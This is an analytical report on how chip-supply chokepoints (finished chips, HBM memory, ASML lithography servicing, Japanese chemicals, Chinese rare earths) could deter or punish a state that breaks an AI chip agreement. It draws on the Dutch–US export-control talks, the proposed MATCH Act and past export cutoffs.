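Stocks would add a little to that. Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that the part meant for AI chips, 70–80% of the total, was mostly HBM. The world HBM market was worth about $11.2 billion in the previous quarter, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows Nvidia using over three-quarters of it. At that rate, the stock would have covered four or five weeks of Nvidia's use at most. Nvidia has since bought ahead and had $160 billion of memory commitments by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar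 to $160 billion*. But these commitments are for future deliveries, which an export ban would interrupt.

The memory makers have little to spare either. SK hynix has effectively sold all the DRAM and HBM it will make through 2029, and its customers want more than twice what it can supply, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. A violator could not easily find a replacement. The shortage would also protect SK hynix if the violator were Taiwan, because it could sell to other customers as long as the memory could be packaged elsewhere. It would protect SK hynix less if the violator were the United States, because four American designers used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025.

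Withholding servicing and spare parts from chip factories would take even longer to have an effect. ASML's machines need maintenance by the company about every six months, according to an expert cited in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. CNAS expects a servicing ban to significantly degrade China's immersion DUV machines within a year. The loss of wafers would then take 8 to 14 weeks to affect chip sales, and another one or two quarters to affect data centres. The total delay would be between 11 and 21 months.

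I would be a mistake to read much precision into this range.

The estimate comes from advocates of a servicing ban, and it concerns DUV machines in China, not the EUV machines in Taiwan and South Korea. Critics quoted in *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, doubt that a ban would stop China, because its engineers could take the machines apart, modify them and copy them. But if ASML can disable its newest machines remotely, as Pham and Scholten report, production could stop at once, and the loss would reach data centres about five to nine months later.

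Refusing to sell new lithography machines would take the longest to hurt, because it wouldn't affect existing factories. CNAS says a DUV machine may last up to 30 years with regular servicing. A refusal in December 2026 would mainly hurt factories due to open in 2028 or later.

| What the supplier withholds | Rough delay before computing capacity falls behind | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | 3–6 months | How many sold chips are still in Taiwan |
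| HBM | 5–11 months, including stocks | How much memory Nvidia now holds |
| Servicing and spare parts | 11–21 months | Spare-parts stocks, and whether the DUV estimate applies to EUV |
| New lithography machines | Probably 2 years or more | How much existing factories can still expand |

### A frozen stock of chips

The cost of standing still depends on how fast everyone else is growing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 and expects similar growth in 2026. If a state's stock would have tripled every year but is frozen instead, then after *t* years it has

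1 / 3^*t*

of the capacity it would otherwise have had. That is 58% after 6 months, 33% after 12 and 11% after 24. Growth may be slowing a little. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and if that continues, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The shares would then be 63%, 40% and 16%.

A real cutoff would take time to stop the stock from growing, so the next table keeps the tripling but lets capacity grow normally until a delay near the middle of each range has passed.

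| Cutoff | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate freeze | 58% | 33% | 11% |
| Finished chips (4.5-month delay) | 87% | 50% | 17% |
| HBM (8-month delay) | 100% | 69% | 23% |
| Servicing (16-month delay) | 100% | 100% | 48% |

These figures assume that growth stops completely after the delay, which is too harsh an assumption for a servicing cutoff and probably for an HBM cutoff. The United States would still have memory from Micron, for example. If that let American companies make a fifth of their planned additions to capacity, and the rest stopped immediately, they would have 47% of their planned capacity after one year and 29% after two. Designers can also stretch scarce memory, and SK hynix has already allowed for some customers moving from 12-layer stacks to 8-layer ones.

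The United States would also start with a large lead. Pham and Scholten put its share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74% and China's at 15%, though they note that the Federal Reserve considers the data uncertain. If American computing power stayed fixed while everyone else's tripled each year, the rest of the world combined would catch up in just under a year, and China alone in about 17 months. This calculation overstates how quickly they would catch up, since most other countries buy chips that American companies design.

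### Whether the violator could win first

A government that cheats to get ahead in AI presumably hopes to use its lead, for example to break into rivals' computers or speed up its own research. A cutoff would come too late if that takes three months, but if it takes three years, the violator would have only a small fraction of the computing power it had planned on.

Nobody has measured how long it would take, but there are some hints. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best openly downloadable models six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A secret lead in hacking might therefore last about half a year before others caught up, and a violator would want to use it within that time. After six months, a cutoff of finished chips would have reduced the violator's expected capacity by only about 13%, and a cutoff of HBM would not have reduced it at all.

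A frozen stock of chips can also become more useful as algorithms improve. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026). At the low end of that range, better algorithms would make up for a year of missing hardware growth. Rivals that knew the same methods would benefit too, so the violator would still lose ground to them. But a state that had cheated to develop AI systems that do research might keep their discoveries secret. Barnett points out that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress just by running, without another large training run.

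The violator could also move chips from other work. The five best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used only 10–15%. Much of the rest ran software such as recommendation systems for advertising and social media. A determined American government could take over some of those chips, at considerable cost to their owners, and give a secret project far more computing power than any one developer has now.

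A cutoff is therefore a weak deterrent if a state seeks a quick advantage. It works much better against a state that wants to stay ahead for years, because the loss compounds and the gains from cheating would have to outweigh it. Its deterrent effect depends heavily on what the violator's leaders believe. If they expect AI to give them a decisive advantage within months, a chip shortage two years later will not deter them.

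### Factories in the United States

The threat would also weaken if the violator developed its own suppliers. Pham and Scholten note that the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside over $50 billion for domestic manufacturing, and that TSMC, Samsung and Intel are all building factories in the US. TSMC's first Arizona factory began volume production in late 2024, and in 2025 the company raised its planned investment in the state to $165 billion. Samsung has a large factory project in Taylor, Texas, and agreed in 2025 to make AI chips there for the carmaker Tesla.

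Trade deals have added to the pressure to build in America. South Korea promised to invest $350 billion under an agreement whose details the two governments published in November 2025. In January 2026 Taiwan agreed that its companies would invest $250 billion in return for lower tariffs and easier chip-import terms for firms that build American factories. Neither total measures chip capacity, because the Korean sum includes $150 billion for shipbuilding and a pledge can take many years to become a working factory.

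These factories would reduce dependence on Taiwan first. When Nvidia showed its first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. TSMC also plans packaging plants in Arizona, and a Taiwanese export ban would do less damage once they are running. TSMC's American factories would still need help from its engineers in Taiwan, at least for newer processes.

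U.S. dependence on foreign memory will probably last longer. SK hynix announced a plant in Indiana in 2024 that would stack and package HBM from 2028, but the memory dies would come from South Korea. The new factories that SK hynix described to investors in October 2026 are in Cheongju and Yongin, both in South Korea. Micron is American and is building factories in Idaho and New York, but in 2025 it made most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). The company benefits if customers believe this, but its order book is full, so the forecast is plausible.

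Moving production from Taiwan to Arizona reduces Taiwan's leverage but leaves that of the Netherlands and Japan much as it was, because an American factory would still use Dutch lithography machines and Japanese photoresist, wafers and packaging film. Pham and Scholten accept a TSMC factory in Arizona as a hedge that keeps the wider network intact, but they think that copying the whole supply chain inside the United States would destroy the mutual dependence that deters aggression. They also worry that the United States would be less willing to defend Taiwan's factories if it no longer needed them.

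If Taiwan were the violator, the same factories would make punishment easier. The United States would still have some advanced production at home, so it would lose less by cutting off Taiwanese plants.

### What China still needs

China depends on foreign suppliers mostly for older equipment. ASML sold 70% of its immersion DUV machines to Chinese customers in 2024, according to CNAS. IO+ reports that China bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that over 300 are now running in its factories. Chinese engineers can make AI chips on these machines, such as Huawei's Ascend, by printing a layer in several passes, though this costs more and produces more defective chips. Chinese firms spent $38 billion with the five leading foreign equipment makers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022.

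Those purchases show that China still needs foreign tools, but they also give it a reserve to use if supplies are cut off. Chinese buyers stockpiled memory too. Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million HBM stacks in December 2024, just before new American controls blocked such sales. At eight stacks per chip, that would be enough for about 875,000 AI chips. A supplier that announces a penalty in advance should expect the violator to stockpile before it takes effect.

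China is slowly developing its own lithography tools. SMIC has been testing a DUV machine from the Chinese startup Yuliangsheng. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine, but CNAS does not expect it to be commercially useful before 2030. Chipmakers also need years to fit a new tool into their production. For memory, Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next AI chips would use HBM of its own design. So withholding service and parts for China's existing DUV machines is probably the best threat suppliers have, and it should remain a serious one until the late 2020s.

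CNAS and Pham and Scholten disagree about whether carrying out that threat now would make it lose its effect sooner. Pham and Scholten argue that broad controls push China to replace foreign suppliers faster. CNAS replies that China has been committed to self-sufficiency for over a decade and will stay committed with or without such controls. It also argues that a servicing ban would slow China down, since its few experienced lithography engineers would have to choose between repairing old machines and developing new ones. CNAS may be right about the next few years. But a servicing ban already in force could not deter China from tampering, because a penalty for breaking an agreement has to be held in reserve.

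### What is left to threaten

The same problem applies to everything China already cannot buy, including EUV machines and advanced HBM. The proposed MATCH Act would also cut off servicing for its DUV machines. Each new control leaves suppliers with less to withhold if China later joins a chip agreement and cheats, unless they first restore some access.

American policy on the H200 has partly done that. By June 2026 Washington had cleared sales to around 10 Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, which could now lose deliveries after a violation. The threat is modest, because H200s already delivered would keep working and the chip is well behind Nvidia's current Rubin. Smuggling weakens it further. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. CNAS researchers have also called it an illusion that chip sales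 can trap China inside the American technology ecosystem.

Washington's frequent changes of policy on the H200 may matter more than the chip itself. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the US approach erratic, because the president has relaxed controls on the H200 while Congress has tried to tighten them. Copeland's theory implies that access to chips restrains China only while China expects to keep that access. If China expects a later president to restore whatever it loses, the penalty looks temporary. Chatham House adds that the changes make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. A lasting cutoff would need those governments' help.

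## Dutch leverage over the United States, from the 2022 export-control talks to the MATCH Act

Washington has sought that kind of help from the Netherlands since 2022, when it began pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling advanced DUV immersion machines to China. The disputes since then are the best available test of whether a supplier state can constrain the United States, because the Netherlands is home to the only maker of EUV machines and the two governments wanted different things. If a chokepoint gives a small ally power over American decisions, these disputes should show some sign of it.

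### The talks on DUV machines

The American controls of October 2022 did not cover machines from ASML's Dutch factory, so the Biden administration asked its allies to adopt similar rules. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said that November that the United States could not simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too". According to Dylan, President Biden raised the subject with Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, at the White House in January 2023, and later that month Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached a deal with the Dutch that neither government published.

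The Dutch rules, issued in June 2023, required a licence for DUV machines that could align a new pattern over the previous one with an error of 1.50 nanometres or less. Alignment matters because Chinese factories print a layer in several passes, and each pass has to line up with the last. The rules covered ASML's three most advanced DUV models but not slightly older ones such as the NXT:1980i.

In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over those older machines by applying the zero limit on American content to machines with an alignment error between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres. ASML then needed an American licence to send one to an advanced Chinese factory. In September 2024 the Dutch government adopted the same 2.4-nanometre limit, as Washington wanted. This ended the American claim and returned the licensing decisions to the Dutch.

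In September 2023 the Dutch government issued licences that allowed ASML to keep delivering the newly controlled machines until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of the company's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, discussed the shipments with ASML's chief executive in November, and in January 2024 the Dutch government revoked the licences for two of the models.

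About 15 months passed between the first American rules and that revocation, and Chinese buyers used the time to stock up. The United States wanted this cutoff, and the Netherlands had agreed to it. Allies that began negotiating a penalty only after discovering tampering could easily take as long.

### The case that the Dutch had leverage

Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, spent a few weeks researching the talks and interviewing senior former officials from both governments. He coded their answers on questions such as whether the Netherlands would have acted on the same timetable without American pressure. He concludes that it would not have. One former US official said the Dutch acted "because the United States was forcing them to".

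The Dutch did get something in return. The October 2022 controls hurt American toolmakers first, especially Lam Research. They also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories make up for their lack of EUV machines. Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, said publicly that allies had wanted the United States to have "skin in the game", and he called the controls a down payment. A former official told Dylan that the controls were a bet that the Dutch would agree quickly.

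The slow timetable also looks like a Dutch success, since ASML kept selling for a year after the deal. Even the American rule of October 2023 may have suited the Dutch government, because it could blame the United States if China complained about lost deliveries.

Dylan finds these arguments weaker on closer inspection. The United States would not have imposed the October 2022 controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed the whole timetable in advance, including the delay. The extra shipments do seem to have exceeded what Washington expected, but the Dutch revoked the licences soon after American officials found out about the shipments.

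Former officials also credited the Dutch with strengths other than ASML's monopoly: a small group of technically capable officials, close cooperation between the government and the company, and Rutte's personal attention. These strengths probably helped the Dutch negotiate details, but they would be less useful for making the United States give up something it badly wanted.

### Why Washington held back

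Throughout the talks, the United States could have used the foreign direct product rule to control ASML's machines without Dutch consent. One former official called the rule a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to use. Several former officials regretted not moving faster.

Former US officials said the administration delayed the rule mainly because it valued the alliance. Biden had promised to repair relations with allies, and Sullivan has said publicly that the administration preferred working with them to coercing them. Some officials also worried that allies would respond by designing American parts out of their products, which would weaken American leverage in the long run. No former US official cited the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for the delay.

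This is the most direct evidence available on how Washington regards a supplier's chokepoint, but it has serious limits. The study is a preview of a forthcoming paper and does not say how many people Dylan interviewed. He counted the reasons that came up at least once in the transcripts, so his count would miss an official who privately worried about retaliation but did not mention it. Former officials may also prefer to remember their restraint as loyalty to an ally. Dylan reports no Dutch threat to cut off the United States, so his interviews show that an unspoken threat had little or no effect but cannot show what a serious one would have done.

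I find the result believable anyway, because it fits what the officials said about how a fight would have gone.

One of them found it "hard to see the Dutch winning out" if the two countries retaliated against each other. Another thought that using ASML as a weapon would take more tolerance for risk than the Dutch had ever shown.

The officials' worry about redesigned products suggests a slower kind of leverage. If the United States used its rules against allies often enough, ASML and others would have reason to find non-American suppliers. That prospect seems to have influenced U.S. officials somewhat, whereas the possibility of a sudden cutoff did not. But redesigning an EUV light source would take many years, so it could not serve as a penalty for tampering.

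### Three conditions for leverage

From this case Dylan draws three conditions that a middle power has to meet:

1. It controls something that the leading power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing that input would cost the leading power more than the cutoff would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation, at least for a relevant period.

Escalation can be vertical, with harsher steps in the same field, or horizontal, spreading into fields such as finance or defence.

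The Netherlands clearly meets the first condition. It has trouble with the second, partly because most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. A Dutch ban on exports to the United States would hit Intel, Micron and TSMC's factories in Arizona, but not that supply. To reduce it, the Dutch would have to withhold machines or servicing from Taiwan and probably South Korea. That would punish two states that had not cheated and cut ASML off from its main EUV customers. Dylan expects that even slowing EUV deliveries would bring "mutually assured destruction at best".

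The third condition is even harder to meet. If the Dutch refused to sell new machines, American computing capacity would probably take two years or more to fall behind. If the United States stopped exports of light sources from San Diego, ASML could not finish any more EUV machines once it had used up its stock. The dispute would therefore harm the Dutch long before it harmed the Americans. Withholding servicing would hurt the United States sooner than refusing sales, and disabling machines remotely would hurt it sooner still, though ASML's customers might never trust the company afterwards.

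Dylan attributes this imbalance to the structural power of the United States. He thinks this power gives the country escalation dominance, meaning it can answer each step in a dispute with one that hurts the other side more.

He chose ASML because it is the chokepoint most likely to give a middle power leverage. If ASML fails the test, weaker chokepoints should fail too. That reasoning is sound when it comes to substitutes, but ASML also depends unusually heavily on the United States. A Japanese photoresist maker has a less complete monopoly but probably needs far fewer American parts, so Japan might do better on the second condition. It would do no better on the defence part of the third condition, since it also relies on American troops.

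### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, IO+ reports, BIS could extend American jurisdiction to foreign machines that contain US technology. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relies on the bill's Senate sponsors, describes a stricter rule that would require the Commerce Department to apply American controls.

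Biden's officials could have applied the foreign direct product rule to the Dutch but decided not to. If the law made the controls compulsory, a later administration could not make the same choice, even if it valued the alliance.

China provided 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could reduce ASML's revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. Those figures presumably include lost machine sales, because estimates of ASML's service revenue in China are usually only $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

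But ASML could absorb the loss. It expects China's share of its sales to fall to around 20% in 2026, and it made a €5 billion profit in the third quarter alone (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). JPMorgan estimates that the bill would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*).

IO+ expects China to retaliate, perhaps by restricting exports of critical raw materials to Europe and the United States. Under decrees that China issued this year, a foreign company also risks severe penalties if it backs out of a contract because of another country's sanctions. ASML might then have to break either American or Chinese law.

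The bill's supporters in Congress have tried to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the plan as early as July. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, 2026) reports that support grew in November after spying allegations connected with Nvidia, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China.

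On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the defence package. This was the last approval the bills needed to be included, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 5 December Congress had not held its final vote but hoped to do so before the holiday recess. If the president signed the bill in late December and the 150 days began then, the deadline would fall in late May 2027.

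One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. European critics had complained that Washington was restricting ASML while Nvidia kept selling AI chips to China. The package partly addresses that complaint, much as the October 2022 controls did by hurting American toolmakers first.

### Objections without a threat

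The Dutch government has objected to the bill for months. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, went to Washington in June to lobby against it and seemed irritated after the talks, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten also raised it there. In November the foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond US borders "unacceptable between partners", and Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to".

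At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has a direct interest through Zeiss and Trumpf. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who had joined by video. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination on an equal footing. He also denied that European controls were leaking.

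None of these public statements included a countermeasure. France's trade minister said Europe would see what Congress decided. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the cabinet was working with Brussels and preparing for the bill to pass, but Quell's report of the debate mentions no plan to retaliate. When the EU complained to the White House, officials replied only that Congress was acting on its own initiative, according to a senior European official whom 葉 cites.

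Governments may be making threats in private, or may have decided that a public threat would win votes for the bill. Some critics have publicly argued for a tougher stance. IO+ notes that they accuse the Dutch government of letting Washington push it around for years, even though ASML is Europe's strongest geopolitical lever.

According to Faisal, negotiators softened the bill by replacing its ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement for American permission. Faisal does not say who secured the change. European pressure may have helped, but so may lobbying by ASML or American toolmakers.

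It would also be a mixed success for the Dutch. A servicing licence that Washington can grant and withdraw is more flexible than a ban, and withdrawing it could serve as a penalty if China later joined a chip agreement and cheated. But the United States would decide when to withdraw it, so the Netherlands would have lost control over one of the few penalties that could hurt China before the end of the decade.

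### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

If the Netherlands wanted to retaliate through the EU, the obvious tool would be the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law the EU adopted in 2023 after China blocked Lithuanian goods in a dispute over Taiwan. The law defines economic coercion as a foreign country applying or threatening a measure that affects trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The MATCH Act seems to fit this definition well, because it would restrict ASML's trade unless the Dutch changed their export rules.

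| Step | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | European Commission | Normally up to 4 months |
| Find that it is coercion | Council of the EU, by qualified majority | 8–10 weeks |
| Negotiate and, if that fails, choose countermeasures | Commission, with a vote by representatives of the member states | About 6 months |

Possible countermeasures include tariffs, limits on imports and exports, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on services, investment and intellectual property. They must be proportionate to the harm. Refusing to supply any EUV machines would be hard to justify in response to a bill that cost ASML a tenth of its revenue, but slower export licensing or limits on American technology companies might be acceptable.

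A qualified majority needs 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. No single government can veto the finding, which is an advantage over EU foreign-policy sanctions, which any one government can block. The Netherlands and the five countries that backed it in November have about 45% of the population and would need at least nine more states. Objecting to a bill is also a much smaller commitment than voting for a trade fight with Washington.

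The instrument is also slow. If the Commission opened an examination on the day the MATCH Act became law and both institutions used their full time, the Council would reach its finding after about 25 to 27 weeks, four to six weeks after the American deadline. Countermeasures might not begin for a year. The Commission could move faster, or start from the threat alone, but it would need strong political backing.

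The dispute over Greenland in January 2026 was an obvious occasion to use the instrument. On 17 January, President Trump threatened tariffs that would start at 10% on 1 February, rise to 25% in June and last until the United States had a deal to buy the island. President Macron of France wanted the EU to use the instrument. Governments also discussed reviving tariffs that the EU had prepared during an earlier dispute and then suspended, which covered €93 billion of American goods. The European Parliament stopped work on approving a trade deal with the United States.

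On 21 January Trump dropped the threat after talks with Rutte, who by then was secretary general of NATO. The EU had not activated the instrument.

Trump's reasons for backing down are unclear. American share prices had fallen sharply the day before, and the talks with Rutte gave him something to present as an achievement. The prospect of European retaliation may have contributed, both directly and by worrying investors. The case suggests that European governments will consider retaliating against the United States when it threatens an ally's territory. The dispute lasted only four days, so it does not show whether those governments would have stayed united through months of votes and American counter-threats.

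### How far this applies to tampering

The disputes over ASML were about sales to China, not a US breach of an agreement. The Netherlands could tolerate giving way because it had become warier of China itself and ASML kept growing after the restrictions. If it gave way over tampering, it could be letting another state secretly build AI systems that a chip agreement was meant to prevent. A Dutch government might accept much greater harm to its own interests to stop that.

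A proven breach could also bring the Dutch more allies. The MATCH Act mainly threatens a few toolmakers and their suppliers, yet five other EU governments supported the Dutch. Tampering would harm every state that had kept the agreement, including Japan and South Korea. The United States would find it harder to present its retaliation as a security measure against China.

In another respect, the Dutch would find it harder to punish tampering than to resist the 2022 export controls. In 2022 they only had to keep allowing sales that ASML wanted to make, and they still gave way. To punish the United States, they would have to start a dispute against ASML's wishes and keep it up until Washington changed course. Even with proof of a breach, ASML would still depend on the light-source factory in San Diego, and the Netherlands would still depend on the United States for military protection.

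American officials showed restraint in 2022 and 2023 because they valued the alliance, but that restraint may not carry over either. A president who had ordered tampering with chips that allies relied on would already have put the alliance at risk, and might worry less about damaging it further.

The Netherlands therefore looks very unlikely to cut off the United States on its own, even after a proven violation. We can infer much less about a joint response from the evidence, because none of these disputes reached that stage. An agreement could improve the odds by helping its members meet Dylan's third condition, for example with stocks of critical parts or a promise to share the cost of American retaliation.

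The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument could help the Netherlands with that retaliation, but probably not with the original penalty. Chip tampering would not meet the EU's definition of economic coercion unless it came with a trade threat. If Washington then threatened tariffs to make the Dutch lift a penalty, that would meet the definition. The EU would still need months to respond, so the Netherlands would have to withstand the first round of pressure without the instrument's help.

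Dutch leverage would be much more useful if the violator were Taiwan or South Korea rather than the United States. The United States would probably want the penalty, and American light sources and export rules would then support a Dutch cutoff. The record since 2022 suggests that the Netherlands would join in if Washington pressed hard enough, although ASML might ship many machines first.

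## What happened when governments did cut off chip inputs

Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, a fellow US ally, in 2019. In 2025 China restricted rare earth exports during its trade dispute with the United States, and it blocked exports of car chips after the Dutch government took control of a Chinese-owned company. Taiwan announced chip controls against South Africa the same year. These cases are only analogies, because none of the disputes concerned an AI agreement. The Netherlands has never withheld chip inputs from another US ally, and it never went beyond threats in its disputes with Washington.

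### Japan and South Korea, 2019

In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan protested that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims. On 1 July 2019 it announced tighter controls on exports to South Korea. Its official reason was that South Korea had mishandled sensitive goods, but news media mostly saw the move as retaliation for the court rulings, according to *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024).

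The controls covered photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (used to etch and clean wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (used in screens). From 4 July exporters needed a licence for each contract instead of one licence for many shipments. In August Japan also took South Korea off its list of preferred destinations (EY, 2019). Japan could now delay or refuse any of these sales, though it had not banned them.

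Hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell 83.7% by volume between June and July, to 479 tons, according to finance ministry figures in The Japan Times (2019). To separate the effect of the controls from other changes, Makioka and Zhang compared these exports with Japan's sales of the same chemical to other countries and of similar chemicals to South Korea. The estimated effect on the logarithm of export value in the third quarter of 2019 was −3.440, which means a change of

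exp(−3.440) − 1 ≈ −0.968,

or a fall of about 97%. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time pretending that the controls had applied to some other product or destination, and chance rarely produced so large a fall. Exports were still depressed in 2021.

South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride barely changed, however, because it bought more from the United States and Taiwan. Japan had supplied only 32% of these imports by value in 2018, and China 63%. But the customs category includes grades not pure enough for advanced chips, so the figures probably understate how hard the Japanese product was to replace.

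The controls had no clear effect on exports of photoresist or polyimide. The photoresist controls applied only to the kind used in EUV lithography, which made up less than 1% of the customs category by weight. Korean imports of photoresist from Belgium rose about tenfold in value, mostly because the price per kilogram went up, which suggests that buyers had switched to the expensive EUV kind. Samsung reportedly bought it from a joint venture between a Belgian research institute and the Japanese company JSR. South Korea therefore got around the Japanese government's controls while still relying on a Japanese company. To make such a cutoff work against a violator, Japan would also have to control what its companies made abroad.

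Dumas (2021) writes in *Japan-South Korea's Rivalry* that the restrictions threw the electronics industry into disarray. Lasting damage is harder to find in the data. The quantity of chips South Korea exported fell in late 2019, but demand for memory was weak then, and Makioka and Zhang call the result inconclusive. They also estimate that South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell by 98.6% in the third quarter of 2019, and suggest that firms postponed purchases because they were unsure of getting the chemicals. I'd treat that figure with caution, since a few very expensive machines can dominate a quarter's trade.

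South Korea responded with a plan to spend 7.8 trillion won over seven years on domestic production of 100 strategic products. The Korean company Soulbrain learned to mass-produce high-purity hydrogen fluoride, and ETNews reports that it doubled its production capacity. But South Korea's imports of photoresist and polyimide from Japan rose in 2020. The dispute also spread to defence. In August 2019 South Korea said it would end an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan, but it reversed course in November, hours before the agreement expired, after the United States pressed it to stay.

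Japan eased the photoresist controls in December 2019 but kept the other two in place (Shilov, 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*). It lifted the remaining controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed to compensate the victims through a Korean foundation. Japan more or less got its way on compensation, but it took almost four years. The controls may have contributed little, because the new president also wanted closer ties with Japan for other reasons, including the threat from North Korea.

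Japanese suppliers probably lost some sales as a result. Combined sales at four Japanese chemical companies fell by about 15% between 2018 and 2021, while sales at their South Korean subsidiaries grew. Makioka and Zhang consider this evidence only suggestive, because the sample is small and they did not separate out other causes, such as the pandemic.

### China's rare earths and the truce with Washington

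On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for the magnets made from them. The rule applied to every destination, so it also affected European and Japanese buyers.

China's magnet exports in May were 74% lower than a year earlier. Shipments to the United States fell to 46 tonnes that month, and Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it was short of magnets. Washington accused China of holding back export licences and retaliated with restrictions on chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane. After talks in London in June, China approved more licences and the United States withdrew those restrictions. Magnet shipments to the United States recovered to 353 tonnes in June.

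The second round began on 29 September, when the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed firms. China responded on 9 October with much broader controls, which added five rare earths. They also covered foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, in effect copying the American de minimis rule with a far lower threshold. Sales for use in advanced chips would need case-by-case approval.

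Most of these controls never took effect. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, American share prices fell sharply, and on 30 October Trump and President Xi agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States suspended its 50% ownership rule and new port fees on Chinese ships for a year and halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl.

These were real concessions by a stronger economy, but they covered only measures the United States had introduced in 2025, not its older controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools. China also made concessions, including a promise to buy American soybeans, and the American tariffs would have hurt China too. China's rare earths helped it reverse recent American moves, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to the truce.

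The truce has held so far, though not securely. As its 10 November 2026 expiry approached, Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that the controls could return automatically and halt production of goods from smartphones to fighter jets. On 9 November China extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026), while the two governments continued to negotiate a broader deal (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026).

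China has also extended until 27 January 2027 a separate suspension of its restrictions on exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). But the licensing system from April 2025 is still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China can therefore slow deliveries of dysprosium and terbium without announcing anything new.

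### Could a rival punish the United States?

The main problem with relying on allies to penalize the United States is that they need its protection. The rare-earth dispute suggests that China could impose the penalty instead. China does not need American protection, and it has shown that it will restrict exports to the United States and can do so within days. It would also have a strong motive to respond if the United States tampered with governed chips to build forbidden AI systems, because it would probably have more to fear from those systems than any other state.

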